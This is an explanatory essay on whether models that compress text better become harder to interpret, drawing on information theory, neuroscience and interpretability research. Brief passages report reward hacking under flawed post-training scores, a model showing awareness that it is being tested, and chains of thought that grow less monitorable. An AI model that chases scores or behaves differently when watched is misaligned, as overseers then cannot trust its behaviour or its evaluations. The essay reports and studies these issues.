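# Whether better compression makes neural networks harder to read

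## What compression and legibility mean in a neural network

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts a very large body of text as well as possible. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant, today largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust the weights further based on a score for success.

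Nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, so it is unknown at first. Interpretability is the field that tries to work it out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the effort back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can spread one concept over many units. By the mid-2010s, researchers were examining individual units by hand, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

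In information theory, predicting text well is the same task as compressing it, and a compressed file is hard to read. This is one reason to expect better compression to make neural networks harder to read. Whether anything similar holds inside a network depends on what "compress" and "read" mean there, and people use both words in several ways.

### Why prediction is compression

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. A symbol with probability 1/2 needs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 needs 3, and one with probability 1/1,000 needs about 10. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, so a codeword of that length takes up 1/2ⁿ of the available space. A code wastes no space when each symbol's share equals its probability, which means 1/2ⁿ = p, or n = −log₂ p.

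Take four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 fit them exactly and cost 1.75 bits per symbol on average. Someone who wrongly thought all four equally likely would use two bits for each and pay 0.25 bits too much. In general, if the true probabilities are p and the model's are q, the average cost is the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q = H(p) + D(p‖q).

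H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can get below it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for wrong probabilities and the only term that shrinks as a model improves.

Each codeword must be a whole number of bits long, so a token that a good model predicts with probability 0.9 takes at least 1 bit, although its ideal length is 0.15 bits. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding an entire message as one number. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the piece for the token that actually occurs, divides that piece according to the model's next prediction, and repeats this until the message ends. Two symbols with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/16 wide. Identifying an interval of that size takes about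 4 bits, the sum of the symbols' ideal lengths of 1 and 3 bits. The decoder recovers the tokens by running the same model and making the same divisions. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that for long messages the method comes within a couple of bits of the ideal total.

Developers minimize this quantity in pretraining. Their loss function is the average of −log p over the tokens, usually with the natural logarithm, so it is in nats rather than bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). On text outside the training data, this average is the prediction loss. Its exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as predicting a fair coin flip.

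### Data, weights and features per dimension

To measure how well language models compress text, Greene encoded a megabyte of English news from 2026 with the Qwen3 models, released a year earlier. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The ordinary compression programs gzip and zstd reduced that to 3.03 and 2.47. Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million weights, reached 0.80, and Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion, reached 0.60.

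Those figures assume that the receiver already has the model. If the sender must transmit it too, at one byte per weight, the smaller model adds 600 megabytes to a one-megabyte file, and the total rises to about 4,800 bits per byte of the file. The description length is the number of bits needed to encode the model plus the number needed to encode the data given the model. For a large enough file, the bits saved on the data exceed the bits added by the model. Qwen3-0.6B saves about 1.67 bits per byte over zstd, and its weights take 4.8 billion bits, so by Greene's extrapolation its total becomes smaller than zstd's at around 2.88 gigabytes of similar text.

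Counting weights is a crude way to measure a model's code length. Greene also describes prequential coding, in which the sender and receiver start with identical random weights. The sender encodes each batch of text with the current network, and both sides then train on that batch in the same way, so the sender never has to transmit the weights. The total code length is the sum of the losses along the way, which is the area under the training curve. A network that learns quickly therefore gets a short code even if it is very large.

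People who worry that better compression makes networks harder to read are concerned with how densely a network packs information, meaning the number of distinct things it represents per internal dimension. Neither calculation measures this. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and represents 3,000 properties of the text. A successor with 4,000 dimensions and 12,000 properties could predict much better, and its density would still be three per dimension. Qwen3-14B needs a quarter fewer bits than Qwen3-0.6B to encode the news text and has 23 times as many weights, but these figures don't show whether its density is higher, lower or the same.

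### What there is to read

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, and a layer's width is the number of dimensions in its activations. Many layers contain neurons, single hidden units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a nonlinear function to it, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. An input's representation is the pattern of activations that stands for it.

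A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a separate variable, usually as a direction in activation space. If "this text is in French" is a feature, the activation vector shifts along one direction when the text is French, and measuring how far the vector lies along that direction recovers the variable.

A network would be easiest to read if each neuron stood for one feature, but researchers find many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that look unrelated. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. When two such features are active together, each adds an error, called interference, to the reading of the other. Superposition can work because only a few features are active at any moment, and how well it works depends on the geometry of the directions.

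To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The number of directions m is usually much larger than the width, and training penalizes solutions with more than a few nonzero coefficients f. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights. "Sparse" here means that few features are active at one time. Other researchers use the word for networks in which most neurons are inactive, or in which most weights are zero, and a network can have any one of these properties without the others.

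Legibility, the extent to which people can read a representation, is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the variables are recoverable, so that some method can extract them from the activations; that they are recognizable, so that a person who sees a variable can tell what it tracks; or that the whole description is short enough to use. A representation can easily meet some of these criteria but not others. A sparse autoencoder may recover a recognizable feature from a layer in which every individual neuron looks uninterpretable. A chess program may contain a variable that is simple to extract and improves its play, although no human player has a concept for it. A catalogue of ten million clear features is of little help to someone who needs to know by tomorrow why a model gave a particular answer.

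### The argument and the reply

The case for pessimism has three steps:

1. Capability follows prediction loss: models that can do more are models that compress text better.
2. Lower loss requires a denser internal code, with more features per dimension.
3. A denser code is harder to read.

The reply is that text describes a structured world, so the most efficient way to predict text is to represent the reusable regularities behind it, such as grammar, physical objects and people's aims. People think in terms of many of the same regularities, so a better compressor may contain variables that people recognize more easily.

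The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of legibility. Densely packed features may be hard to recover, because overlapping directions are hard to separate. The reply is about whether people can recognize the features once they are recovered. Both sides could be right about the same network if its features were hard to extract but familiar once extracted. On its face, the idea that lower loss requires a denser code looks the weakest of the three claims, because a developer can also lower the loss by making the network wider. Much more data supports the link between loss and capability, and a good part of it appeared only in November and December 2026.

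### Does capability follow prediction loss?

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) paired DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with an arithmetic coder. Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, but it compressed image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and speech recordings to 16.4%, not counting the size of the model. PNG compressed the same images to 58.5%, and FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla had evidently learned something that applies beyond text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about thirty public models on twelve benchmarks. Average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of around −0.95. This trend cannot continue indefinitely because benchmark scores stop at 100%, and the models predate the large-scale use of reinforcement learning.

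Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget. A simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy when the ratio of training tokens to weights was fixed, and it extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", the training of a compressor. He proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers, with limits they would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. He also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, the raw predictors before post-training,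 on held-out code from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so the unit should be nats per token.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives several of the values. It also gives the scores Anthropic assigned to the finished models on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The perplexities below are calculated from the log-perplexities.

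| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | no score |

If the tokens are the same throughout, a file of this code that compresses to 100 kilobytes with GPT-4o's base model compresses to about 84 with GPT-6.2 Astra's. Nearly all of that gain is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range is roughly four to ten times and that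 the capability index did not speed up as much.

Some people doubt the shape of the curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports a concern about the change of tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, so the loss per token can rise while the size of the compressed file stays the same. If uncorrected, such a change could hide real progress in the flat years, but it would not explain a steep fall among later models that share a tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. The blogger thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely, and largely accepts the flat stretch as real, which would mean that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

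Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attacked the proposal on the same point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence, shown in the table, is that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 compresses better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic's own models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, on Anthropic's separate scale, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, a conclusion Faisal (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

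Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to distort once a limit depends on it. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or add other training objectives, and get a worse loss without a worse final product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer loses almost nothing by doing this. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of November 30, 2026, gives an extreme example of how loose the logical connection between loss and capability is. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it probability zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, so is the model's perplexity, however capable it may be otherwise.

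Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If developers could not lower the loss any further, they would train smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, in which flawed scoring of practice tasks can teach a model to chase the score. Anthropic gave four models the same post-training, and in automated audits the rating for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

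Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much of the link remains. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's capability score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. These two predictors fit the scores well (R² = 0.90). At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models over the period. The 52% in the study's title is the ratio of these two rates. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture, which weakens Ord's further suspicion that OpenAI's curve mostly reflects a greater emphasis on code in training. The sample is small and contains no closed models, but it suggests that roughly half of recent progress accompanied better compression.

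A measure that misses half of progress is a serious problem for a regulator, but it only narrows the argument about legibility to gains from pretraining. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points of capability at the same loss, so it gives no reason to expect a denser code in o1. Gains from pretraining were slow at OpenAI for about three years and have been fast since February 2026.

Those gains also affect how important it is to read a model's internals. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people can monitor. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI found models completed more tasks without a written chain of thought as their loss fell, and that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less readable. Kaplan expects the models used for monitoring to improve along with the models they monitor. But when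 a model solves a problem without writing down its steps, the only trace of those steps is in its activations.

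## Efficient codes before deep learning: noise or recognizable features

Both sides of the argument predate deep learning. The idea that an efficient code looks like noise comes from information theory, while the idea that it picks out recognizable parts of the world comes largely from vision research. One of the founders of the second idea later decided that compression was the wrong goal for a brain.

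### Coin flips and the codebook

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), defined the redundancy of a source as one minus the ratio of its entropy to the largest entropy possible with the same symbols. He estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only patterns within about eight letters, so the structure of the language determines about half of what people write. This redundancy lets readers restore missing letters. In a language with no redundancy, any sequence of letters would be reasonable text, and any grid of letters would make a crossword puzzle.

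Compression removes this redundancy. The four-symbol code from the previous section, which is one of Shannon's own examples, shows the effect. With the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for A, B, C and D, the message ABACADAB becomes

01001100111010,

which has seven zeros and seven ones. The balance follows from the code. A codeword starts with 0 if the symbol is A, which happens half the time. If it starts with 1, the second digit is 0 if the symbol is B, and B has half of the remaining probability. The third digit separates C from D, which are equally likely. Every digit is therefore a fair coin flip whatever came before it, and no test on the digits alone can show that the source was biased.

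Without the codebook, an eavesdropper can't tell a correct decoding from a wrong one. If the eavesdropper guesses that the codewords are 1, 01, 001 and 000, the same digits decode to BCACAAB, with one digit left over, and nothing about that message looks suspicious.

Few sources have such convenient probabilities. Suppose a source produces A 90% of the time and B 10%. An encoder that takes the letters in pairs could use 0 for AA, 10 for AB, 110 for BA and 111 for BB. It needs 0.645 digits per letter, although the entropy is only 0.469 bits, and the waste shows in the output, where only 23% of the digits are ones. Encoding three letters at a time reduces the length to 0.533 digits per letter. In general, the less redundancy a code leaves, the more its output resembles tosses of a fair coin. *The Imaginary Sliding Window As a New Data Structure for Adaptive Algorithms* (2008) proposes using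 already compressed text as a ready supply of nearly random digits.

How close compressed output comes to random depends on the test. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) proves an exact result for codes that give each symbol its own codeword. The encoding of a typical infinite message is perfectly random if and only if every symbol's probability is 2 to the power of minus its codeword length, as in the four-symbol example. For codes with a fixed output length, *Second order asymptotics in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness* treats the general claim as folklore and shows that it fails under a strict measure, the output's statistical distance from fair coin flips. This distance and the probability of a decoding error, each on a scale from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1 in the long run. An ideal statistician could therefore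 distinguish the output of a fixed-length code that almost never fails from fair coin flips, even if the output is nearly random digit by digit.

In all these examples, only the output looks like noise. The codebook is a short table that anyone can read. A language model's weights correspond to the codebook because they supply the probabilities. A separate program, the arithmetic coder, uses those probabilities to produce the noise-like digits. Shannon's result therefore gives no reason by itself to expect unreadable weights. It is more relevant to activations, which one layer passes to the next as a kind of message, but only if the message has to fit into too little space.

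### A signal that looks like heat

Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended the result to electromagnetic signals in 2004. They imagined a sender with a fixed average amount of energy per message and a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls. Each possible arrangement of photons in the tube stands for one message. The information per message is Shannon's entropy, which has the same formula as thermodynamic entropy, so physicists already knew what maximizes it at a fixed average energy. The average number of photons in a state with energy ε must be

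1 / (e^(ε/T) − 1),

where T is the temperature in units of energy. This is the distribution for black-body radiation, the glow of a warm object. Opening one end of the tube sends the message on its way with its information intact. No other signal from the same volume with the same average energy can carry more. If one could, running time backwards would trap it in the tube and beat a maximum that is already proved.

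A receiver who does not know the format therefore cannot distinguish an optimally encoded signal from thermal radiation. Looking for patterns within particular frequency bands does not help, because any regularity there would mean the encoding was not optimal. For a transmitter and receiver of one square meter each, one meter apart, with one watt of power, the maximum rate is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second.

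This limit requires a receiver that measures everything about each photon, including its sideways position or momentum. Most receivers record only energy, timing and perhaps polarization. For those receivers, the limit is 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, and the best signal has the spectrum of a warm body in a one-dimensional world, which is easy to tell from ordinary heat. Lachmann and colleagues call the argument a thought experiment and give no method for reaching the limit. It is still the purest version of the pessimistic view, in which any pattern that would help an outsider wastes capacity. It also assumes that the sender cares only about capacity and that the receiver already has the format.

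### Shortest programs and two-part codes

Entropy is a property of a source, so it is of little use for describing a single string. Shannon mentioned a machine that computes the digits of π. Its entropy is zero, and nobody needs to transmit its output because the receiver can build the same machine. But an engineer who ignores where the digits come from can treat them as random.

Andrei Kolmogorov's measure of complexity covers such cases. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Choosing a different programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. A million digits of π have very low complexity. Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than longer strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

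The shortest program for a string x cannot itself be compressed. Suppose it has 1,000 bits and an 800-bit program prints it. Adding a fixed instruction of perhaps 50 bits to run the result would give an 850-bit program for x, which contradicts the assumption. Vereshchagin and Vitányi write in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that such a program contains no redundancy, so every bit is information, but the information may be meaningless. For example, the shortest program for a string of coin flips is almost certainly the string itself, which is all noise.

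To separate meaning from noise, Kolmogorov suggested a description in two parts. The first part specifies a set S that contains x and captures its regularities. The second gives the position of x in a list of that set, which takes log₂|S| bits. The total is

K(S) + log₂|S|.

A string of 1,000 binary digits, with 250 ones and no other pattern, can be described in two parts. The first gives the length and the number of ones, which takes about 20 bits plus a short fixed program. About 2⁸⁰⁶ strings fit that description, so the second part needs about 806 bits to identify the right one, and the total is still well below 1,000. The 20 bits describe the structure, and the 806 bits are noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give astronomical observations as a more interesting case, where the first part contains the laws of gravity and the second contains the particular circumstances of the observations.

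Minimizing the total is not enough to get this separation, because a set that contains only x also reaches the minimum but puts both the noise and the structure in the first part. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that the aim is to find the simplest first part that keeps the total close to the minimum. In a 1999 paper quoted there, Jorma Rissanen called the bits of that first part the "interesting" ones.

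Optimists can point out that the best description of data from a structured world begins with the structure, which in the astronomical example is a law physicists recognize. Pessimists can point to how that first part is written. A program that people can follow repeats familiar names and forms, but a shortest program has no such repetition, so reading its first half doesn't help anyone guess the second.

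How strongly compression favors such a text depends on what else needs encoding. If a readable version of the laws took 10,000 bits and the shortest version took 1,000, the readable one would add only 0.0009% to the description of a billion bits of observations. In a neural network of fixed size, though, any capacity used for a readable layout is unavailable for encoding further regularities. However, no general procedure can find shortest programs, and there is no particular reason to expect training by small adjustments to arrive at one.

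Kolmogorov proposed plotting how short the second part of a two-part code (the noise) can be for each limit on the length of the first part (the structure). According to *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024), this curve is flat for every string that has little information in common with the halting sequence, the record of which programs eventually stop. The paper also argues that strings in the physical world are of this sort, so two-part codes are useful only with further limits on the permitted models.

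Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put the limit on computing time in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They define "epiplexity" as the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a computing budget, and they count the rest as random. They roughly estimate epiplexity as the area under the training curve above the final loss, which is one part of the prequential code length.

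Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, shows why the amount of computing available matters. With unlimited computing, the shortest description is the rules and the starting grid, and a predictor can run the rules from there. A predictor with less computing does better to learn what kinds of objects emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave. A person watching the grid would also talk about gliders, so here the shortage of computing makes recognizable objects worth representing. Finzi and colleagues stress that the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another, so a model with much more computing than a person could divide the world differently.

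### Saving impulses

Nerves are also communication channels, and they pass messages to other cells that have to act on them. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what the relays between sense organs and the brain are for. One answer he proposed was that they recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information, which is close to an argument the psychologist Fred Attneave had made in 1954. A morning newspaper similarly leaves out that the sun set last night, because readers already assume it did.

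In this deliberately simple model, a fiber either carries an impulse in a given short interval or does not. A relay can adjust only one limit on capacity, the average number of impulses, and nerves normally fire in far fewer than half of the intervals. A less redundant code therefore uses fewer impulses. It assigns outputs with few impulses to common inputs and outputs with more impulses to rare ones.

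Barlow's example has two input fibers, A and B, and two output fibers, X and Y. Both inputs fire fairly infrequently, and B hardly ever fires without A. The frequencies below are illustrative.

| Input | Frequency | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | silent | silent |
| A alone | 10% | fires | silent |
| A and B | 9% | silent | fires |
| B alone | 1% | fires | fires |

Over 100 intervals, inputs A and B use 29 impulses and outputs X and Y use 21, with no information lost. Y repeats B, and X fires when A and B differ. A physiologist who stimulated only A would conclude that X responds to A, and would be wrong whenever B fired as well. X has a clear meaning, but the physiologist would have to think of testing A and B together to find it. Barlow predicted that efficient recoding would often produce units like X, which respond to fairly complex features of the input rather than the simple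 ones an experimenter would try first.

The same paper describes how a code could become very easy to read. The sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibers, and a channel with more fibers can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. Barlow speculated, partly for amusement, that at the highest level a single active cell out of a million might represent everything an animal senses at one moment. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a skilled writer evokes a complicated scene at about four words a second from a vocabulary of around 10,000. An impulse in one such cell would carry so much information that a response like salivation could depend on it alone.

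### Edges from sparse coding

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field showed what an efficient code for natural images looks like when only a few of its elements can be active at once. They wanted to explain the simple cells of the primary visual cortex. Each of these cells responds most strongly to lines or edges of a certain orientation and scale within a small area of the visual field.

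They described an image I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, with coefficients aᵢ that change from image to image, and minimized

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error over all pixels, so it is smaller when the code keeps more of the information. The second term penalizes activity, and it penalizes many small coefficients more than a few large ones. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and σ is a scale. With S(x) = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), which have the same total energy.

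Olshausen and Field took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, each 512 pixels square, filtered them, and cut them into training patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch, the algorithm found the coefficients that minimized E. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the 192 patterns, which started out random, to reduce the average E. The patterns settled after about 400,000 patch presentations.

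Almost all of the patterns had become small, oriented and edge-like, and together they covered the positions, orientations and scales in the patches. Training lowered the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The patterns only approximately matched simple cells in the cortex. They spanned 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2.

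The objective does not mention edges, but not every economical description of images produces them. Principal component analysis, for example, finds patterns at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variance as possible, with uncorrelated coefficients. When Olshausen and Field applied it to patches from natural scenes, the patterns spread over the whole patch, and most did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell. Uncorrelated coefficients can still depend on one another in more complicated ways, and lines and edges create such dependences.

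The features sparse coding finds also depend on the structure of the data. Olshausen and Field built artificial images from a few active elements each, using single pixels, gratings that fill the whole patch, or overlapping localized waves, and the algorithm recovered the elements in each case. It found edges in photographs because photographs consist of localized, oriented structures, and it would presumably find nothing recognizable in data without sparse parts. The method also did not explain the more complicated cells at later stages of vision. Their 1997 follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, in which the patterns necessarily overlap.

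### Why redundancy came back

In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) gave up his earlier idea that sensory coding reduces redundancy. He still held that sensory redundancy is crucial, but judged that his original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons. His reasons were partly anatomical: the two human optic nerves have just over 2 million fibers, while the primary visual cortex alone has probably about a billion neurons. Unless nearly all of those neurons are almost always silent, for which Barlow saw no convincing evidence, the cortex has far more capacity than the incoming nerves, so the redundancy must rise.

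The other reason is that compressed codes are hard for a brain to learn from. Such a code typically keeps many neurons active at once, each at nearly the same high rate. To learn that a certain sight precedes food, an animal has to estimate how often that sight occurs. In a compressed code, usually no neuron is active only for that sight, so no single place in the brain can keep the count. Combining counts from neurons that also respond to other things makes the estimates unreliable and slows learning.

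Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin estimated how many more elements it takes to count inputs than to distinguish them. Distinguishing R different inputs takes only log₂ R two-state elements, or 10 for about 1,000 inputs. In their simple model, counting those inputs reliably and efficiently takes about R elements, or 1,000. Adjustable connections between the elements reduce that number, but it remains far above 10.

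Barlow argued that redundancy is useful because an animal's knowledge of its surroundings consists largely of regularities in what it senses. The animal needs these regularities to predict events, pick out faint signals and learn. He therefore thought that coding should make hidden redundancy explicit and immediately recognizable. The brain should still economize on active neurons, but the total number of neurons can grow. An active neuron then signals an important event, much as a road sign gives a hurried traveler a direction without all the evidence for it. Barlow admitted that such a code would be exceedingly difficult to achieve at the scale of a sensory system. He also questioned whether Shannon's redundancy is the right quantity to measure, since the brain may instead need less overlap between the representations of things it must tell apart.

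### What the added constraint changes

Compression produced codes that looked like noise when capacity was the only concern and the receiver already had the codebook. The edge detectors and countable events came from codes that also had to meet another condition. Not all of these conditions make a code easier to read, and noise tolerance is the least reliable at doing so.

A perfectly compressed message has no protection against errors. If the first digit of 01001100111010, which encodes ABACADAB, flips, the message becomes CACADAB and the receiver can't tell. Shannon calculated that a channel carrying 1,000 binary digits a second, with one in 100 wrong on average, can transmit at most 919 bits a second, so at least 81 digits in every 1,000 must be redundant. The simplest protection is to send each digit three times, a pattern anyone would spot. *Finite-Block-Length Analysis in Classical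 and Quantum Information Theory* (Hayashi, 2016) describes how engineers have moved to much less wasteful schemes. Low-density parity-check codes, for instance, use many arithmetic checks, each on a few digits of a long block, and an outsider would have much more trouble finding this redundancy.

Sparsity helps a reader more, provided that the data consist of parts that occur a few at a time. Designing a code to be easy to use is the most direct way to make it legible, but what counts as easy depends on the user. Barlow's user is an animal that has to count events and learn from them, and people have similar needs. Human concepts may also be efficient codes, an idea Barlow traced to Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson, who thought that concepts and laws of nature serve "economy of thought".

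The pretraining loss of a language model includes none of these conditions. Any pressure toward a usable code has to come from the network itself, such as from its fixed width and what the next layer can extract. Researchers add sparsity afterwards by training sparse autoencoders on the network's activations. The objective is much the same as the one Olshausen and Field applied to images, so some of the clarity of the features these autoencoders find may come from the sparsity constraint rather than the network.

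## The hypothesis that stronger models form clearer concepts

Around 2017, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who has worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, drew a graph for a talk of how easy models are to read as they get stronger. The curve fell, rose and then fell again. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described the idea behind the graph in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah replied that the post was a fairly accurate account of his views.

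On this view, very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, has one coefficient for each input. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations instead. Models with more capacity can express the right concepts, which makes them easier to read again. Olah expected models to keep getting easier to read until they reached about human level. Beyond that, their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

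"Alien" abstractions could still be understandable. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, belonged on the curve, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He expected them to be very useful to anyone who mastered them, and to take more and more effort to understand. He had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from ordinary image classifiers. Hubinger suspected that the curve's final decline depends on who is reading the network, and that it might not occur at all for an overseer with enough AI assistance.

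The rising part of the curve is the part relevant to compression. If a model uses confused concepts only because it can't express better ones, then a model that predicts better should also be easier to read, at least up to human level.

### Is there a valley?

Olah's examples were image classifiers. A model with no hidden layer that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset is easy to understand, because its score for each digit is based on a weighted sum of the pixels, and a person can view the weights as a picture. Adding one hidden layer makes the model very hard to understand. Larger networks with convolutions, small filters that slide across the image, are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a photo classifier from 2012, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret. Olah found InceptionV1, from 2014, even clearer, although in 2026 researchers were still disputing what its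 neurons represent.

In a comment on a later post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah warned people not to take the graph too seriously, because it was a vague intuition that might be wrong and his observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. He also offered other explanations for the trend. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from a harder dataset, so they may have memorized fewer peculiarities of individual training images. Larger networks may also have less superposition, because they have more neurons for their features. These two effects could combine, since a feature that responds only to a very specific case is almost never active and is therefore ideal for sharing neurons with others. The trend could also be a peculiarity of vision models, or only of the ones he studied. Olah suspected a mixture. To the extent that width or data explains the trend, a model that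 was stronger for some other reason would be no easier to read.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that language models follow the curve. One-layer transformers are easier to read than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to read. The post's author replied that the large models of the time might not have left the valley yet. This is hard to test, because the horizontal axis has no scale and the author can place any model wherever its legibility fits. One commenter suggested measuring how much ability people can explain, rather than what share of it. A one-layer transformer does very little, even if people may understand nearly all of it. Olah himself thought superposition was the main obstacle in language models, whose features are typically much sparser than those of vision models.

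Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post about a year after it appeared, pointed out that familiar concepts can still be hard to recover. People understand one another's concepts easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to find those concepts in the wiring and chemistry of the brain. Even if a network's concepts are recognizable, a full description of it may be long. Olah, who was optimistic about finding such concepts, hoped to translate networks into code that people can follow, but he accepted that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel.

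### How a small network learned to add

The best-understood example of a network moving from a messy solution to a clean one is a small transformer that learns modular addition. In addition modulo 113, sums start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and a width of 128 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

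A lookup table would have been enough for the training pairs. In the final weights, Nanda and colleagues instead found an algorithm that treats addition as rotation around a circle:

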